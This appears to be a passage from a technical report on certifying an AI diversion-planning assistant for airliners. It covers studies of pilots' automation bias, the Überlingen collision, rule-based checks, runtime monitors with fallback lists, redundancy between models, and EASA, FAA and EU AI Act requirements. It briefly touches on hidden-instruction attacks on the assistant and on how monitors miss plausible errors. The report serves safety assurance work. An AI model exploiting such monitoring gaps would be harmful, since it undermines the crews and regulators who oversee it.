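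The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. The aid also helped them overall, raising the number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100. A developer who looked only at average performance would have seen an improvement and missed the new errors.

Airline pilots made the same kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly a simulator in which some of the automation failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots shut down an engine when a cockpit message falsely indicated that it was on fire, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose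 a fire.

The experiment closest to the diversion assistant is in *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), which gave 32 professional pilots one of four versions of a diversion tool in a flight simulator. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool recommended Hanover, which had good weather and good ground connections to Hamburg. But the tool did not consider traffic, and other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it up. The experimenters had told the pilots that the tool ignored anything not shown in its table.

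Six of the eight pilots who received AI recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had the same table but no AI. A difference this large in that direction would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. The size of the effect is very uncertain with so few pilots, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.92 to 39. The "AI" was a scoring formula the researchers tuned by hand, but it gave pilots the same kind of ranked list as a learned model would.

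The mistake at Hanover combines both kinds of error. The pilots followed a recommendation that was poor because of something the screen did not show.

### Lower rates in newer studies

Several newer studies report much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), people made an identification, saw a decision aid's advice and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to wrong advice in 9.0 percent of cases and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9 percent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimate across a medically important threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and turned 38 right answers into wrong ones, so the rate of automation bias was about 7 percent.

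These rates are not comparable with Skitka's 65 percent. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, whereas Skitka counted only cases where the aid was wrong. Participants in both newer studies had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Neither study's rate includes errors of omission.

Expertise probably helps too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it used experts doing their usual work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with little reason to be careful. But the pilots who chose Hanover were also experts doing a task from their own job, so expertise is not a reliable defence.

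*Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* models how advice affects decisions in air traffic control. Twenty-four people each made 2,400 judgements about whether two aircraft would come too close, some with an aid that was right 90 percent of the time. Correct advice improved their accuracy, and wrong advice reduced it. In the model that fitted their answers, advice slows the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer. People therefore still look at the traffic, but they need stronger evidence to contradict the aid.

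Recent trials of actual assistants have been small. According to CORDIS, 21 commercial pilots tested AIR-DA in autumn 2025. Unmanned Airspace reports that eight controllers, each with over ten years' experience, received AI advice on resolving conflicts in another trial. Such trials can show how people use an assistant, but they can't measure a modest bias. If each of the 21 pilots made three flights with AIR-DA and 5 percent of those 63 flights led to an error, the trial would contain about three errors.

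### Time and independent information

Checking the diversion assistant's advice takes fuel as well as attention. If a crew spend ten seconds on each of 60 notices, they need ten minutes. With 45 minutes of fuel and a 30-minute reserve, they have only 15 minutes to spare, so they will probably check only the notices for the first airport on the list. Similarly, when a passenger had a heart attack over the sea in Zhang and colleagues' study, the pilots tended to consider only one airport and look for reasons against it. The nearest airport was a good choice, so the shortcut did no harm in that scenario.

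More time alone doesn't stop pilots from relying too much on the tool. They did so only in the Hamburg closure, which was also the only scenario without time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate of automation bias was about 7 percent with or without time pressure, although the mistakes seemed to be larger under pressure.

Independent information is scarcer in a cockpit than in Skitka's experiments, where accurate gauges were always in view. For example, a crew whose tablet uses the same NOTAM database as the assistant has no independent way to find a closure that the database is missing.

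*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers, found that they work safely with imperfect tools because they know when each tool is unreliable and how to work around it. They learn this from daily use and from colleagues. Pilots have little chance to learn it about a diversion assistant because they rarely divert. The 32 pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study had a median of 2,500 flight hours but only 1.5 diversions.

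### Willingness to disagree

A crew may follow advice it doubts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. The diversion assistant should therefore make it as easy to select the third airport on its list, or one not listed, as to accept the first.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the tool highlighted slightly wet runways in red. Many pilots thought the runways were fine but found the red hard to ignore, and some turned to Hanover because of it. Even among the eight pilots who saw highlights but no recommendations, four chose Hanover without considering traffic.

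In the study by Mosier and colleagues, making some pilots accountable for their performance did not make them significantly more careful. In a further experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and having a second crew member did not help. The students lacked a real crew's training in checking each other, but Skitka reports that pilots in two-person crews also showed automation bias in a parallel NASA simulation.

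### Conflicting advice at Überlingen

Another source of advice can make matters worse if nobody has settled which source to follow. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two stations, told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance system TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the contradiction, but the crew followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

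Either the controller's instructions or TCAS alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, it would have been about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev when their paths crossed. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. The danger arose because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

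German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise.

Maintenance work in Zurich that night had disabled both the visual collision warning and the main telephone system. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call, but could not get through. A safety assessment would have been wrong to treat the warning and the telephone call as independent safeguards.

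A crew using the diversion assistant could face a milder version of this conflict if the assistant ranks Birch first while the dispatcher recommends Cedar. The TCAS rule does not apply here, because the assistant does not coordinate two aircraft as TCAS does. The crew also usually has a few minutes to talk during a diversion. The airline could tell crews that whenever the assistant and dispatcher disagree, they should set the ranking aside and work with the dispatcher to compare both airports using the original notices.

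### Explanations, confidence displays and training

Explanations have a mixed record. Zhang and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, explanations often made people, including experts, trust an AI more even when it was wrong. The coloured highlights in their own tool showed which criteria an airport failed, but could not show the traffic in Hanover because traffic was not a criterion.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) tried a more promising kind of explanation. Controllers watched two AI agents direct simulated traffic, with a display showing which aircraft each agent treated as relevant. The controllers saw that one agent was responding to the risk of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although the difference in speed was only 12 knots, and concluded that the agent was too cautious. The evaluation was qualitative, and the controllers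 observed and commented instead of controlling traffic, so the study shows that they could diagnose a mistake, but not that they would make fewer errors at work.

This kind of display also gives pilots information they want. In Zhang and colleagues' interviews, 17 of 32 pilots wanted to know what the tool took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the reserve. Only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. A line on the diversion assistant's screen reading "not considered: traffic, fire cover" might prevent more errors of omission than a paragraph explaining why it recommended Birch.

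Confidence displays are better supported by evidence. In a motion simulator, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw a confidence level that changed with conditions. Those with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. The benefit depends on the displayed confidence being accurate.

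Another icing experiment compared an aid that described the ice with one that told pilots what to do. When the information was wrong, pilots with either aid did worse than pilots with none, especially if the aid gave commands. This is some evidence for listing each airport's problems instead of ranking the airports, although the Hanover results show that a list can bias pilots too.

In Skitka's experiment with pairs, students who learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt did not reduce either kind of error.

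A stronger measure is to show the recommendation only after people have made their own choice. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduces overreliance but that users dislike it. Some of their pilots proposed it, and one compared it to how a captain should hear the first officer's opinion before giving his own. Of the eight pilots who received recommendations, only two considered traffic in Hanover, and both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. The diversion assistant could prompt the crew to name an airport before it displays the ranking, but it would have to skip this step in a very urgent case.

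In the ethics part of its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to ensure that an AI-based system carries no risk of creating overreliance, attachment or addictive behaviour, or of manipulating its user (objective ET-02). Taken literally, this objective is impossible to meet, because the aids in these experiments caused some overreliance even when people knew the aids could be wrong. Developers could instead have the assistant give crews deliberately wrong and incomplete advice in a simulator, then compare those crews' decisions with the decisions of crews who have no assistant.

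Such a test needs many more pilots than the published tests had. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between bad-decision rates of 20 and 30 percent, developers would need about 290 pilots in each group. At the 150 euros that Zhang and colleagues paid each pilot, fees for both groups would total 87,000 euros, which is probably small compared with the cost of certification.

### Rule-based checks

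Machines can stop some bad advice before the crew see it. The simplest barrier is a rule-based check, in which ordinary code tests each airport against written limits. Engineers can trace every rule to a requirement, and the code doesn't get tired or trust the model. Three checks matter most for a diversion:

- Runway length: the available runway must be at least as long as the calculated landing distance plus a margin.
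- Fuel: the aircraft must arrive with at least its reserve.
- Weather: visibility, cloud and wind must be within limits at the time of arrival.

Suppose the airline adds 15 percent to the calculated landing distance, and Alder's short runway is 2,100 metres long. On a dry runway the aircraft needs 1,800 metres, or 2,070 with the margin, so Alder passes. If rain raises the distance to 2,000 metres, the aircraft needs 2,300 with the margin, and Alder fails. A checker that uses the dry-runway distance when the runway is wet will wrongly pass Alder.

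The fuel check also depends on the wind. In still air, the 41-minute flight to Cedar leaves 39 of the 80 minutes of fuel. With a headwind of 120 knots, the flight takes 55 minutes and leaves 25 minutes of fuel, less than the 30-minute reserve. A checker that used airspeed instead of speed over the ground would wrongly approve Cedar.

If the check rejects the first airport, the cause of the mistake may affect the other airports too. If the language model misread one closure because a NOTAM office changed its wording, it may have misread others. Instead of promoting the next airport, it would be safer for the assistant to show the crew which airport failed and why, and to withhold the whole ranking if more than one fails.

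Rules can't catch a poor choice that breaks no limit. Hanover would have passed all three checks because its runway was long enough, the weather was good and the aircraft could reach it. Rules also can't catch a breach of a limit that nobody wrote down, such as fire cover at night.

### A monitor with a simpler fallback

Runtime assurance extends the idea from checking one output to supervising a system while it runs. The standard ASTM F3269 describes such a design for aircraft functions that are too complex for engineers to verify fully. A monitor watches the complex function and the state of the aircraft. If a safety limit is about to be broken, a switch transfers control to a simpler function that engineers have verified. Engineers can then accept weaker evidence for the complex function, because safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the simpler function.

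The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still work. Suppose a learned system steers a taxiing aircraft, and the fallback needs three seconds to stop a sideways drift of half a metre per second. The monitor must then switch at least 1.5 metres before the edge of the safe area.

For the diversion assistant, the fallback is a plain list of the airports that meet every limit, nearest first. The list must also appear in time for the crew to use it. If an aircraft has 80 minutes of fuel and the only suitable airport lies 360 miles behind it, the return flight takes 45 minutes and the reserve is 30, which leaves five minutes. Each minute of flying away from the airport uses two minutes of fuel, one out and one back, so the list must appear and the crew must decide within two and a half minutes.

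The design suits an adviser less well than a control system. A monitor can calculate that an aircraft is drifting towards the runway edge, but it has no similar way to measure whether a legal ranking is unwise. It can check for late output, broken limits and, with a detector for unfamiliar inputs, data outside the design domain. Switching to the fallback list also changes what the crew see. If the ranking disappears and returns every few seconds because the position data are close to a threshold, it will distract them. Once the fallback list has appeared, it should stay until the crew ask for a new ranking.

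A fallback is strongest when it already contains the right answers, as the lookup tables in collision avoidance systems for drones do. In 2021, Damour and colleagues published a hybrid design that uses neural networks to save memory and keeps part of the original table as a fallback. They divide the possible situations into small regions and try to prove, for each one, that the network gives only advice that the table supports. In flight, the system uses the network where the proof succeeds and the table where it fails.

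Christensen and colleagues' Safety Net, by contrast, corrects individual table entries that the network gets wrong. Both designs establish before take-off where the system must not use the network, so it doesn't have to detect the network's mistakes in flight. There is no table of correct diversions to check against, so the diversion assistant's monitor has to look for signs of error and will miss some errors.

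### Dissimilar models and shared mistakes

Developers can also run two different models and compare their answers. If each ranks an unsuitable airport first in 1 of 100 queries and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 of 10,000. A disagreement doesn't reveal which model is right, so the assistant would have to withhold the ranking or show both answers. These errors alone would make the models disagree in about 2 percent of queries. The models would disagree more often when two airports are almost equally good.

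The calculation fails if the models make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of conventional software fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. Some test cases were harder, and programmers working separately had made equivalent errors in handling them.

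Learned models have more in common than those students did, because developers often train them on overlapping data. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two language models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Two models could therefore easily make the same mistake about a strangely worded closure and treat Alder as open. The rule-based checker is less likely to make that mistake because it uses the standard closure code.

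### Combining the barriers

The same problem affects a machine check followed by a crew review. Suppose the assistant gives one wrong answer in 100, the checker catches 90 percent of wrong answers and the crew catch 80 percent. If the crew are equally good at catching every kind of error, the share of wrong answers that gets through is

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0002

or 2 in 10,000. But the checker removes the obvious mistakes, such as a runway that is far too short, and leaves the plausible ones. If the crew catch only 30 percent of those, the share is

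0.01 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.0007

or 7 in 10,000.

| Stage | Wrong answers left in 10,000, if the crew catch all kinds equally well | Wrong answers left in 10,000, if the crew are worse at plausible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 100 | 100 |
| After the checker | 10 | 10 |
| After the crew | 2 | 7 |

Both figures for the crew can come from the same pilots. If they catch 77 of the 90 errors that the checker would also catch, and 3 of the 10 it would miss, they catch 80 of 100. An experiment without the checker would correctly measure 80 percent, but that figure does not apply to the errors the checker misses, of which the pilots catch only 30 percent. Hanover is one of these errors because it would pass every rule, and six of the eight pilots with recommendations did not catch it.

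The worst case is 10 in 10,000, when the crew miss everything the checker misses. With one query per 500 flight hours, the three results correspond to 4 × 10⁻⁷, 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ wrong diversions per flight hour. All three meet the target for a major failure condition but miss the target for a hazardous one.

The checker is worth adding here even if the crew catch few of the errors it misses, because the crew alone would let through 20 wrong answers in 10,000. But a weak checker could do harm. Suppose it catches only 40 percent of wrong answers, and the crew relax because they know a machine has checked the advice, so they catch only 30 percent of the rest. Then 42 in 10,000 get through, about twice as many as without the checker.

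Developers therefore need to measure how often crews catch the errors that pass the checker, with the checker running and the crew aware of it. They can collect such errors by running the assistant on thousands of simulated diversions and keeping the wrong answers that the checker accepts. Pilots then see these errors mixed in with correct rankings, about as often as they would in service. If half the rankings in the simulator are wrong, pilots will check far more carefully than they would on a normal flight.

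## Requirements set by regulators and standards bodies

No binding aviation rule in Europe or the United States yet specifies how developers must test an assistant built with machine learning. The diversion assistant would still have to meet the rules that apply to all aircraft equipment. The material written specifically for AI is either guidance or still in draft.

### What is binding, draft and guidance

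| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CS 25.1309 and CS 25.1319 | Apply to new large aeroplane designs | Safety and security of aircraft systems, learned or not |
| Part-IS | Binding | How aviation organisations manage information security |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, but reaches aircraft only through aviation rules | High-risk AI in all sectors |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 |
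| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds other AI techniques and Level 3 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft; EASA had not yet answered the comments in September 2026 | General standards for trustworthy AI |
| Second NPA | Planned; still to come in September 2026 | Applies those standards to each field of aviation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard in October 2026 | Development of systems that use machine learning |
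| FAA roadmap on AI safety assurance | Strategy, published in 2024 | How the FAA intends to approach AI |

Guidance can become a requirement for a single project. EASA can refer to Issue 02 in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how one applicant will show compliance on a particular subject. The applicant must then meet the objectives it names or agree on another way to provide the same assurance.

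Part-IS is the newest of the binding rules, and it applies to organisations rather than equipment. Design and production organisations have had to comply since October 2025, and airlines, maintenance organisations and air traffic service providers since February 2026. Each must run a management system for information security, assess the risks that could affect flight safety, and report serious incidents to its authority within 72 hours. For an airline with the diversion assistant, those risks would include someone using a stolen password to put a false crosswind limit into the store of company manuals. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking on AI, lists Part-IS among 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, so it may later include duties specific to AI.

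### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must protect the system against poisoned data and adversarial inputs. *Lost in Vagueness* criticised the article because it gives no figures.

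Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft equipment, because the Act leaves civil aviation to its own safety laws. But Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. This is weaker than an order to EASA to incorporate the requirements into aviation rules, which is how mefby describes it. It leaves EASA room to define "appropriate" robustness in terms of evidence that aviation engineers already know how to produce.

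A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These dates do not apply to the diversion assistant, whose developers have to track EASA's timetable instead.

### NPA 2025-07 and the second proposal

EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. The consultation was due to last three months, according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), but AVweb reports that it closed in March. The draft covers Levels 1 and 2, and its general standards deal with AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

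The full title of NPA 2025-07, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), describes the contents as detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA can adopt such documents by itself, and applicants can propose other means of compliance. Binding changes to aviation regulations have to go through the European Commission. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) therefore schedules only an EASA decision for the general standards, in 2027, and no Commission regulation. The second proposal will connect these standards to the regulations for individual fields, and the plan schedules those changes for 2027 and 2028.

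Article 108 covers airworthiness, air traffic services and drones, and EASA plans to adapt the rules for these fields first. If the diversion assistant is part of the aircraft, it falls under airworthiness. If the airline runs the same software on the pilots' tablets, it probably falls under air operations, where the AI rules would come a year or so later.

The draft may also change how EASA deals with overreliance. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of EASA slides promoting the consultation, shows overreliance moving from the ethics objectives to human factors, where developers could measure it rather than rule it out.

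### Learning assurance step by step

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down from requirements to code, then up through tests that compare each part with its requirement. mefby explains that EASA adds a second V for AI, which makes a W. The first V covers the data and the model, and the second covers the software that runs the model on the aircraft. For the ranking model, the steps are as follows:

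1. Developers write requirements for the AI constituent, such as "an unsuitable airport ranks first in at most 5 of 1,000 queries", and define its operational design domain.
2. They work out from this domain which diversions they need as examples, then collect, label and check them. They divide the examples into training, validation and test sets that share no flights.
3. Before training, they choose the type of model, the cost function and the measures they will judge it by.
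4. They train several versions on the training set and use the validation set to choose between them.
5. They run the chosen version on the test set and check its stability and robustness. This completes the first V.
6. Engineers convert the trained model into software for the aircraft's computer.
7. They repeat the tests on that computer and measure how long each answer takes.
8. Reviewers check again that the data were correct and complete, and that the developers handled them properly throughout.
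9. Developers test the whole AI constituent against the requirements from step 1.

Steps 6 and 7 are necessary because the conversion can change the model. Engineers often round the weights to save memory, which can reverse the ranking of two airports with nearly equal scores. The test results from step 5 therefore may not hold for the version in the cockpit.

The process can't detect a missing requirement, such as the one for fire cover, because step 9 only checks the assistant against the list from step 1.

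When an airline buys a language model, the supplier has already carried out steps 2 to 5, usually with data the airline can't inspect and for no particular operational design domain. The developers of the diversion assistant can write requirements for reading NOTAMs and test the model against them, but they can't show that the model's training data were complete or representative.

Issue 02 does not settle what they should do instead. EASA limits Issue 02 to machine learning and deep learning, and places generative language models under "hybrid AI", which it left to later issues. The guidance therefore clearly covers the ranking model, but whether it covers the language model is much less certain.

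### The cap on assurance levels

In Issue 02, EASA does not expect approvals for AI constituents that contain parts at the two highest assurance levels (A and B for aircraft, SWAL 1 and 2 for air traffic systems). EASA bases this limit on the current state of knowledge and intends to revisit it as experience grows. In Halldale, the agency describes the limit on criticality as a deliberate boundary within which innovation can develop.

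The full version of the diversion assistant exceeds the cap, because false advice can be hazardous when fuel is low. To keep the models at level C, the developers need to either raise the minimum fuel in the operational domain or add an independent checker developed to level B.

At least for this assistant, the cap falls close to the point where testing stops being practical, because a hazardous failure condition would require 60,000 failure-free tests instead of 600.

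The cap also slows the gathering of evidence that would justify raising it. Experience with level C systems shows how well learning assurance works in practice, but gives little indication of whether a model could meet an error-rate target a hundred times stricter.

### Proposed Issue 03

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 as the last concept paper in its current roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. mefby's essay on the foreword and introduction also describes three ideas that matter to an assistant like this one.

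The first is a way to accept off-the-shelf models, including language models, under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation of their performance. The diversion assistant's language model could be approved this way, but only for a smaller role. If the limit turned out to be level D, for example, the assistant would have to be designed so that a misread notice had no worse than a minor effect. The developers would then have to use ordinary software to read runway closures from the standard NOTAM codes, and use the language model only for less important details.

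Giving credit for net safety benefit is a larger change. Regulators have traditionally considered how much harm a system's failure could do and given no credit for accidents the system prevents. Under the draft, an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could have the system's required assurance level lowered by one. According to mefby, the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set minimum, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case. The full version of the diversion assistant needs a reduction from B to C, which this change would provide if the board allowed applicants to use it in this way.

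Suppose that crews without the assistant choose an unsuitable airport in 20 of 1,000 diversions. The assistant prevents 15 of these mistakes and causes 5 new ones, which leaves 10. Refusing the assistant would mean 10 more bad diversions. But the reduction would also relax the evidence requirements for the model that causes the 5 new mistakes, and the crews who make them would have chosen a suitable airport without it.

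Proving the benefit would be slow. Researchers would need about 2,300 diversions with the assistant and 2,300 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent. An airline with 200 diversions a year would take 23 years to collect that many. Simulator trials are faster, but pilots in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong.

The third idea is shadow operation, in which a system runs on real flights to gather data before anyone relies on it. Shadow operation can't show that the system improves safety overall, because crews don't see its ranking and so can't be helped or misled by it.

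### The industry standard

The European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE set up a joint committee in 2019 for a single standard, which EUROCAE numbers ED-324 and SAE numbers ARP6983. The standard is meant to give applicants a detailed process to follow, much as existing standards do for conventional software.

The target date for the standard has slipped. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave it as June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) had just invited comments on a draft by mid-September. On 27 October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft and gave a target of 31 December 2026.

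That date probably means "by the end of the year". The same page gives 31 December 2024 as the date of the group's taxonomy report, but slides from SAE and EUROCAE give 12 December. The page also gives 31 December 2020 for an earlier report, four months before the date on the slides.

Applicants may have to start with little explanation of the standard, because EUROCAE plans the supporting information and worked use cases for June 2027, along with an analysis of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning. Authorities also have to recognise a standard before applicants can rely on it, so publication alone would not settle how EASA or the FAA will judge the diversion assistant.

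### The American approach

In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA plans to work within its existing certification system, begin with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which developers freeze before use, from AI that keeps learning in service. It is labelled Version I, so applicants should check for a later version before relying on it.

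EASA and the FAA differ most in how much they specify in advance. EASA is building a general framework for AI, with levels, objectives and an ethics assessment, partly because aviation rules must reflect the requirements of the AI Act. The FAA has no such law and can use special conditions to deal with new technology project by project. This gives early applicants more freedom, but they know less beforehand about what the FAA will accept.

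EASA and the FAA also describe AI differently. EASA describes Level 2B as teaming, in which people and AI share a goal. In its roadmap, the FAA warns against treating AI as a person and keeps responsibility with the people who build and use it. The difference has little practical effect for a Level 1B assistant because both approaches leave the decision with the crew.

The FAA and EASA are otherwise close. The FAA sat on the group that helped EASA develop NPA 2025-07, together with Boeing, Thales, CAE and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. EASA describes its AI rulemaking as intended for international harmonisation, and both authorities are following the same industry standard. Most of the diversion assistant's safety evidence could probably be used with both, but the ethics assessment would be extra work for Europe.

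The American research is also older than its publication dates suggest. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviews methods for verifying learned systems and notes that it remains uncertain how to certify them with confidence. It was published in June 2026, but the work ended in September 2024.

### Objections and replies

The European Cockpit Association wants authorities to certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose decision-making nobody can follow, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, because engineers can't trace a weight to a requirement. EASA answers that the safety level stays the same and only the evidence changes. This is reasonable at level C, where tests can support the claim, but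 the pilots' objection is much stronger at level B, where tests mostly can't. EASA's own cap suggests it largely agrees with them.

The association also opposes giving AI even limited operational authority. The diversion assistant has none, but an update that lets it load the chosen route into the flight computer could give it some.

A third objection concerns data. The association wants pilots' data used only with their collective consent, with compensation, and with safeguards against punishment and commercial exploitation. Learning assurance needs data that represent the whole operational design domain. If pilots at the northern airlines refused consent, the training set could lose most of its examples of night diversions in snow. The two demands are compatible, but developers would have to negotiate for the data before they could plan the training.

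Industry worries about cost. EASA observes that high safety standards push some applicants from machine learning towards knowledge-based methods. This isn't necessarily bad. If a scoring formula that engineers can read ranks airports nearly as well as the learned model, the airline loses little accuracy and avoids much of the work of learning assurance. EASA's general answer is proportionality, which means the amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. A company still has to do a good deal of analysis to find out how much evidence it will need.

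Researchers have questioned whether applicants can meet the objectives. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency commissioned the MLEAP project from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis to find concrete means of compliance with learning assurance. After two years, the project had no tool that could establish by itself whether a data set was complete and representative. In mefby's account of Proposed Issue 03, EASA replies that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, so the aim is to limit and manage the uncertainty. That is honest, but it leaves much to the judgement of the official who decides when the uncertainty is low enough.

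### Approvals so far

No authority appears to have announced that it has certified a learned cockpit assistant for airliners at any assurance level, and Flyways never needed this kind of certification. EASA applies its guidance to projects under way, but this does not mean it has approved them. The worked examples in Issue 02, such as a visual landing system and a tool that suggests radio frequencies, apply the guidance only in part. At an EASA event, Boeing presented its automatic taxiing system and Lufthansa Group presented its language-model assistant for troubleshooting, but both were still investigations.

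Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. If he is right, the diversion assistant's developers have a strong reason to keep it at Level 1B, because loading the route automatically would save the crew a few seconds of typing but could delay the product by years.

### How a model update gets approved

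EASA's draft does not permit certified systems to learn during operation. In Halldale, the agency says developers retrain the model offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change process.

For equipment that is part of the aircraft, European rules sort changes into minor and major according to their effect on airworthiness. A design organisation with the right approval can usually approve a minor change itself, while major changes generally go to EASA. A new font on the screen is minor. A retrained ranking model is harder to classify, because its answers may also have changed on unrelated flights. For the diversion assistant, an update would go roughly like this:

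1. The developers record why they want the change, for example because the model ranks airports badly at night in snow.
2. They work out which requirements, data and parts of the operational design domain it affects, and classify the change.
3. They retrain the model and repeat every later step of the W that the change could affect.
4. They compare the old and new versions on the same test flights, including flights the change should not affect.
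5. The design organisation or EASA approves the new version, and the airline records which aircraft have it.

The comparison in step 4 can reveal problems that don't show up in the average. Suppose the old version is wrong on 10 of 10,000 test diversions. The new version corrects 8 of these errors but makes 6 new ones, so it is wrong on 8 and its average is slightly better. The new version is right on only 8 of the 14 diversions where exactly one version is right, and an equally good model would do at least that well by chance about 40 percent of the time. The developers therefore have no real evidence of an improvement, and they have six new failures to explain.

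If an airline buys a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can replace it overnight with a version that nobody has tested on NOTAMs. The developers should therefore keep a fixed copy and treat each new release as a change to the assistant. New weather reports and notices are ordinary inputs and need no such approval. A new edition of the company manual needs at least a check, since it can change which airports are acceptable.

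### Ten requirements for the diversion assistant

The figures in the table are examples, and an applicant would have to agree on the actual figures with EASA. In the middle column, "guidance" means Issue 02 and "draft" means NPA 2025-07.

| Requirement | Source | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| The developers state what the assistant is for, where it works and what crews must not use it for | Guidance | Tables of the operational domain and operational design domain, reviewed by pilots and dispatchers, with exclusions such as ocean crossings |
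| No part of the AI constituent needs a level above C | Guidance | A hazard assessment that EASA accepts, with a minimum fuel limit or an independent checker |
| No single fault puts a closed runway on the list | CS 25.1309 | A fault tree, and tests in which engineers disable or corrupt one data source at a time |
| The data represent the whole operational design domain | Guidance | Counts of examples for each condition, extra cases for night and snow, and a check of the labels by other pilots |
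| An unsuitable airport ranks first in at most 5 of 1,000 queries | Guidance, with the target from CS 25.1309 | An independent test on the aircraft's computer, with a safety margin and separate results for difficult conditions |
| The ranking disappears when inputs fall outside the operational design domain | Guidance | Tests just inside and outside each limit, with measured rates of missed and false alarms |
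| False positions and hidden instructions cannot cause an unacceptable risk | CS 25.1319 and guidance | A security risk assessment, and repeated attacks by testers who adapt to the defences |
| The airline protects the manuals and accounts that the assistant depends on | Part-IS | An audited management system, access records and a rehearsed incident report |
| Crews can notice and reject bad advice in the time they have | Guidance and draft | A simulator trial with rare planted errors that the checker misses, and a comparison group without the assistant |
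| The airline monitors the assistant, and no new version flies without approval | Guidance and draft | Thresholds set in advance, expert reviews of diversions, and a comparison of old and new versions on the same flights |
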